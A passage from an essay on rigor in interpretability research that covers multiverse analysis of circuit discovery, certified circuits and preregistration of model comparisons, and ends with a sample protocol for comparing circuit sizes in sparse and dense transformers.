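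Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described many components, mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) described few components, mainly in late layers. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they got right was barely above chance, so the circuits were not interchangeable, unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Mahale varied the method as well as the prompts, which may explain the difference.

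Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%, more than fixing any other choice. Fixing the seed, which selected the prompts, made almost no difference. Yet when Mahale split the variance in circuit size, the metric accounted for less than 1%, and ablation combined with the type of contrasting prompt accounted for 79%. A researcher who looked only at circuit size would have standardised the wrong choice. To test a ranking, researchers should therefore split the variance in one model's lead over the other, rather than in a single model's score.

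Circuit size was a hidden cause of disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed only 27% of the time. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit that met the requirements, and these failures were spread unevenly across the four metrics. One metric supplied 52% of the remaining results, rather than an equal share of 25%. In a comparison of two models, uneven failures could favour a model whose analyses tend to fail in cases where it would have lost, so researchers should report the number of failures for each model.

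### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to remove some of this instability. It works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Run circuit discovery on the remaining examples, and repeat both steps 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if it is reliably in the circuit more than 95% of the time, and reject it if it is reliably absent more than 95% of the time.
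4. Treat every other component as undecided and leave it out.

The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a kept or rejected component would get the same decision if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. With deletion probability p and threshold τ,

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Deleting more examples allows a larger r but leaves less data for each run. Anani and colleagues reached r = 59 with larger datasets. Because they could reuse most of the computation, 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run.

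On GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 58% fewer edges on the indirect object task and 75% fewer on the later-year task. On image classes, certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the complete network. Beating the complete network is not a sign of faithfulness, because Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit biased towards answering "crocodile" would do well on images of crocodiles.

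The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the ablation rule, the metric or the discovery method, so it does not replace a multiverse analysis. It could also make comparisons of circuit size misleading, because a model with less stable circuits will have more undecided components, and leaving them out makes its certified circuit smaller. Researchers who compare models by circuit size should report how many components were kept, rejected and undecided for each model.

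### Should every combination count?

A common objection to multiverse analysis is that some combinations of analysis choices are wrong, and counting them hides a real effect or creates false doubt. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can do the same. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) calls a finding robust if its main interpretation stays fairly stable across a justified set of alternatives, not across every possible one.

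A sensitivity analysis should clearly exclude some combinations of choices. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, so a node-level test of that circuit is a mistake. The analysis should also exclude badly tuned searches, because including one for the baseline would reintroduce the tuning problem that the analysis is meant to detect.

Other choices, such as whether to replace a component's activations with zeros or with averages, change the question being tested. Zeros remove everything the component contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Averages keep what is common to all the prompts and remove only what varies between them. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and averages for one who takes that decision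 as given. Pooling results from both methods into one percentage mixes answers to two different questions.

It is better to report such groups separately. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) does this for statistical models by stating competing assumptions about cause and effect and summarising the results that are valid under each. In the invented example, the conclusion depends heavily on which combinations a reader accepts:

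| Combinations accepted | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 4 |
| Averages and resampling only | 16 | 0 |
| Frozen divisor only | 8 | 4 |
| Zeros with a frozen divisor only | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who has seen the results could defend almost any conclusion by choosing which row to report. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that authors can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes letting a wider group choose them. In a dispute over which of two architectures is more interpretable, supporters of each could list the combinations they consider valid, and explain why, before anyone measures a circuit.

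## What would preregistration add to an interpretability comparison?

A researcher who runs a sensitivity analysis can still decide, after seeing the results, which combinations of choices to accept. Preregistration makes such decisions visible, because the researcher writes down the hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, and files a time-stamped copy that others can later compare with the finished paper.

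A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before any experiment takes place, and the journal publishes an accepted study whatever the result (Bell and Kampman, 2021, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*). This protects negative results, but someone has to find willing reviewers at the planning stage, whereas preregistration needs only a trusted time stamp.

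Both practices rest on the distinction between exploratory research, which looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, and confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. A pattern noticed in one set of results needs new data to confirm it, because the results that suggested it will fit it automatically.

### Three choices to fix in advance

Suppose models A and B are equally interpretable, and a researcher hopes to show that A is better. If the researcher tries three independent measures of interpretability and then picks one to report, A has a 7 in 8 chance of leading on at least one. Naming the main measure in advance reduces A's chance of leading on the reported measure to 1 in 2.

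*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of how much the choice of measure can change a model's apparent performance. In a study of how far posts spread on social media, a model predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts with close to 100% accuracy, because few posts do. With the same data and model, predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variance.

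The researcher could also keep trying configurations of A until one beats B. Suppose B's score is the best of 20 configurations, and the researcher is willing to try up to 100 of A. If both models' scores follow the same distribution, A ends up ahead 83% of the time (100/120). With a registered budget of 20 configurations for each model, that falls to 50%.

Dropping tasks has a similar effect. With six independent tasks, A leads on at least four 34% of the time. If the researcher can find reasons to drop up to two tasks that A lost, A leads on most of the remaining tasks 66% of the time. A plan prevents this by listing the tasks, or a rule for choosing them, and the only acceptable reasons for excluding one. These figures are too high because real measures and tasks are correlated, but a researcher can also use all three freedoms at once.

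### Templates for machine learning

Tuning is a form of exploration, so a plan for a machine learning study can't list every setting in advance. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the search space, or the tuning algorithm if the right ranges are hard to predict. They acknowledge that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research.

Hofman and colleagues split preregistration into two parts. Before training, the researcher registers the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After tuning but before using the test data, the researcher registers the final method, the hyperparameters, the seeds and the computational budget, and reports any changes to the first part. This lets the researcher tune freely between the two steps without changing the question to fit the results.

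They tried the template with six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The organisers had to remind several students to commit to one approach. One student kept to a registered plan to fill missing values with the mean, despite later preferring the most common value. Five students saw benefits, but three described responding to a disappointing test result in ways that would have meant going back to the test data, so completing the template does not guarantee that people understand its purpose.

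Conference workshops have tried the more demanding version, the registered report, in which a paper is accepted before its experiments are run. According to Hofman and colleagues, the 2020 and 2021 workshops at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used "preregistration" in this sense. In 2023, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux noted in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that the 2021 workshop and an earlier one at a computer vision conference had apparently not yet led to publications or changed practice, although the 2021 organisers had announced that papers were coming.

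The newest preregistration template is for studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why such studies need one by testing whether an irrelevant starting number pulls a model's later estimates towards it, as it does with people. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts and a few other choices. Depending on the combination, the effect was negative, absent, similar to the effect in people, or stronger.

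Vaccaro's template requires exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, and rules for handling refusals. If a language model does the scoring, the plan must also specify its version and instructions, so the template suits automated interpretability scores. To address hidden searching, researchers must disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. They must also list every variant of a planned robustness check beforehand and report them all. Researchers may still adapt the plan to early results if it includes the rule for doing so, such as "if accuracy is below 20%, lengthen the context by 500 tokens".

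### A ledger of 42 predictions

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, show what a preregistered study of language models can look like. They trained small models that learned to follow a girl's name with "she" and then, in some cases, lost the rule later in the same training run. They registered predictions about which rules would survive, and about what would happen when they edited the evidence for a rule in the training text. Their paper lists the outcome of all 42:

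| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in which text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether public models show the same pattern | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A theory of how much evidence a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing the evidence for a rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring the evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Five other groups | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The table shows that Li and Sreedhar could predict which rules would survive, but that both tests of their theory about the exact boundary failed. A list of successes would hide those failures. Li and Sreedhar had also named seven results that would refute particular claims, and two occurred.

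The unscoreable predictions were those that failed validity checks the researchers had also registered. For example, one edit was supposed to damage only the pronoun rule but also damaged unrelated rules in two of three runs, so they didn't count its prediction, which would otherwise have passed. They also banned adding seeds after seeing a verdict, and they trained models from three more seeds, which nobody has evaluated, for a later test.

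Their plan still had gaps. They predicted that some scores would stay "within noise" but didn't define the term until they came to score the prediction, when they chose 0.05 before computing the verdict. They also registered the plan in their own version-control system, where the owner can alter dates. An independent registry would be stronger evidence of when the plan was written.

### Staged gates and a threshold

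Xin's weight-decay study used preregistered stages to decide whether further runs were worthwhile. In the first stage, Xin used six runs to check whether scaled decay beat constant decay at the shared setting by more than the variation between seeds. The difference was 0.035 and the variation between seeds was 0.001, so Xin went on to a grid of 39 runs and then to a confirmation with four seeds per method.

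Xin also registered three rival predictions for the ratio between the two methods' best settings: 1, 1.36 and 10. The measured ratio was 1.41, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 2.25, which rules out 10 but does not distinguish between 1 and 1.36. Under a different learning rate schedule, the ratio was 0.29, below all three predictions, which Xin reports as an unexplained anomaly. Without registered predictions, it would have been easy to invent an explanation for this result afterwards.

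The third registered element was a threshold of 0.002 bits per byte for a difference to matter in practice. After tuning, the average gap was 0.0026, but its confidence interval extended down to 0.0018. Xin concludes that the gap did not clear the threshold, which implies that the whole interval had to lie above it. The paper doesn't state that rule explicitly, and someone who compared only the average with the threshold would have reached the opposite conclusion. A plan therefore needs to specify how the result will be compared with the threshold, as well as the threshold itself.

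### The nearest case in interpretability

A brief search found no preregistered comparison of two models' interpretability. The nearest study, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), used preregistration to test the interpretability scores themselves. In one common test, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a feature's description. Chen found that the number of marked words often reveals the answer.

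While exploring, Chen found that one could reach an accuracy of 0.905 without reading the description, by answering "yes" whenever a passage had fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in its batch. Chen then froze the rule and registered a test on 500 new features, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.844. The earlier exploration did not weaken the confirmation, because the second test used new features.

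Another of Chen's registered tests shows a limit of preregistration. Chen tested whether a different clue, the position of the strongest activation in each passage, changes the ranking of features, and the verdict was that harm was "not shown". But when Chen planted an artificial clue of this kind in real data, the test missed it in all 200 trials, so the verdict, though honest, is uninformative. Before registering a test, researchers should check that it can detect the effect they care about.

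### Objections

Søgaard and colleagues present the debate in natural language processing (NLP) as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's first worry is that preregistration will slow exploratory work. Socart argues that much research starts from a wish to understand a model, and that nobody could have predicted the most interesting findings. If registered studies also gain prestige, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Zeny replies that researchers need not register exploratory work, and can relabel a study as exploratory if it departs from its plan. Socart's worry is a good argument against requiring preregistration for all interpretability research, but a weaker one against preregistering a study that ranks models, because "A is more interpretable than B" is already a hypothesis.

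Researchers can also write the plan after seeing the results. Socart imagines the physician Hippocrates studying wounded soldiers with two hypotheses, then registering only the one that the soldiers' symptoms already support. Zeny suggests registering before data collection, and Socart answers that most NLP papers reuse existing data. A comparison of architectures can largely avoid this problem, because new training seeds and new tasks produce results that did not exist when the researchers wrote the plan. Vaccaro adds a signed statement that data collection has not begun, which a dishonest researcher could still sign, but the lie would then be in writing.

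Computational experiments are inexpensive, which makes it easy to search privately for a favourable result before preregistering. Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about 36 GPU-hours in total, so someone could repeat a study of that size several times and register the version that worked. Some economists have argued that this makes preregistration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because expense no longer discourages people from searching. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal the analyses that the researcher discarded. For interpretability, the best protection is to have an outsider supply the final tasks, because researchers can't try out their methods beforehand on tasks they haven't seen.

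The hardest objection to answer, which Hofman and colleagues acknowledge, is that preregistration doesn't improve a bad measure. Circuits show how difficult it can be to choose a good one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads, are consistent but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent. Registering either unit would commit a study to one of these weaknesses. A plan can limit the damage by including checks on the measure, but only separate research can show that the measure is good.

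Evidence that preregistration improves research comes mainly from psychology, where registered studies report smaller effects and more null results, according to Vaccaro. This may be partly because careful researchers are more likely to register. Søgaard and colleagues recommend preregistration only where false positives are harmful, because other researchers quickly correct most mistakes in NLP. But they suggest it may be needed for training very large language models, because few others can repeat the training. The same reasoning applies to weight-sparse transformers, which are expensive to train.

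### A model protocol

The protocol below tests the claim that architecture A, a small weight-sparse transformer, has smaller circuits than architecture B, a dense one, at equal loss. The numbers are illustrative. A real team would set them from pilot runs and list those runs in the plan.

The team registers the plan with an independent registry before the first training run that counts toward the comparison. After tuning, it registers the winning configurations. Someone outside the team releases the final tasks only after this second registration.

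**Quantity estimated.** For each final model, the team calculates

S = median over six tasks of log₂(nodes in the smallest faithful circuit)

and then

D = average S for B − average S for A

If D is 1, A's circuits have half as many nodes as B's. The main comparison uses node counts because a sparse model has fewer edges by design. The team also reports edge counts, but these don't affect the verdict.

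**Search.** The team draws all configurations at random from these ranges, using a registered random seed:

| Stage | Setting | Range for A | Range for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 0.0003 to 0.01 |
| Training | Weight decay | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Training | Batch size in tokens | 65,000 to 520,000 | 65,000 to 520,000 |
| Training | AdamW's constant ε | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1 |
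| Extraction | Price of keeping a node | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² |
| Extraction | Learning rate for the masks | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

The plan specifies one method for finding circuits, here the trained masks that Gao and colleagues used. Researchers could otherwise choose from many methods, and *CircuitKIT* alone includes thirteen.

**Budget.** The team follows the earlier plan for two small models, with 24 training configurations for each architecture, five new seeds for the winning one, and 32 pruning configurations for each final model and task. Two rules allow a longer search:

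- If either architecture's winning training configuration has a value at the edge of its range, both architectures get a wider range and eight more configurations.
- If the last eight pruning configurations shrink either architecture's circuits by more than 5% on average, both get 32 more.

Neither rule depends on which architecture is ahead.

**Equal loss.** A model qualifies if its validation loss is between 2.80 and 2.85. Every circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15.

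**Faithfulness.** The search replaces discarded nodes with their average activations. A circuit then has to pass two tests on prompts that the search did not use:

- It gives the same answer as the complete model on at least 90% of prompts. As in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the complete model's mistakes count as answers to reproduce.
- It does so on at least 80% of prompts when discarded nodes take their activations from other prompts.

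The team also prunes every final model for a nonsense task like Drori's. If the nonsense-task circuits in either architecture have less than twice as many nodes as the real-task circuits, the team declares the comparison unscoreable, because a small circuit would then be poor evidence of a real mechanism.

**Exclusions.** The outsider supplies eight tasks in a fixed order. Before any pruning, the team keeps the first six on which both architectures average at least 80% correct. If fewer than six qualify, the comparison can't be scored. If a final training run fails or misses the loss window, the team replaces it with the next seed on a registered list, up to twice for each architecture. If the team finds no faithful circuit for a task, it keeps the task and counts the whole model's size as the circuit's size. The paper reports every failure and replacement for each architecture.

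The team sets the smallest difference that matters at a factor of two, so D has to exceed 1. A smaller advantage would hardly justify the extra resources needed to train A.

**Analysis.** The team calculates a 95% confidence interval for D from the five values of S on each side, using a t-test that allows the two sides to have different variances.

| Interval for D | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 1 | Supported, with A's circuits less than half the size of B's |
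| Entirely below 1 | Rejected, because any advantage for A is less than twofold |
| Includes 1 | Undecided |

With the same invented variation between seeds as in that plan (a standard deviation of 0.5), an estimate of 1.5 would give an interval from 0.77 to 2.23, and the verdict would be undecided even though A is clearly ahead. If A's true advantage is fourfold, the test will support the claim about 80% of the time. The verdict applies only to these six tasks and search ranges. The team also repeats the final scoring with zeros in place of averages and reports the result, but this repeat cannot overturn the verdict.

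The team keeps a public log of every departure from the preregistered plan. Each entry gives the date, the change, the reason, and whether anyone had yet seen circuit sizes for both architectures. Where possible, the paper reports the result with and without the change. If someone had already seen both sets of sizes, the team treats the changed analysis as exploratory and bases its verdict on the original one.
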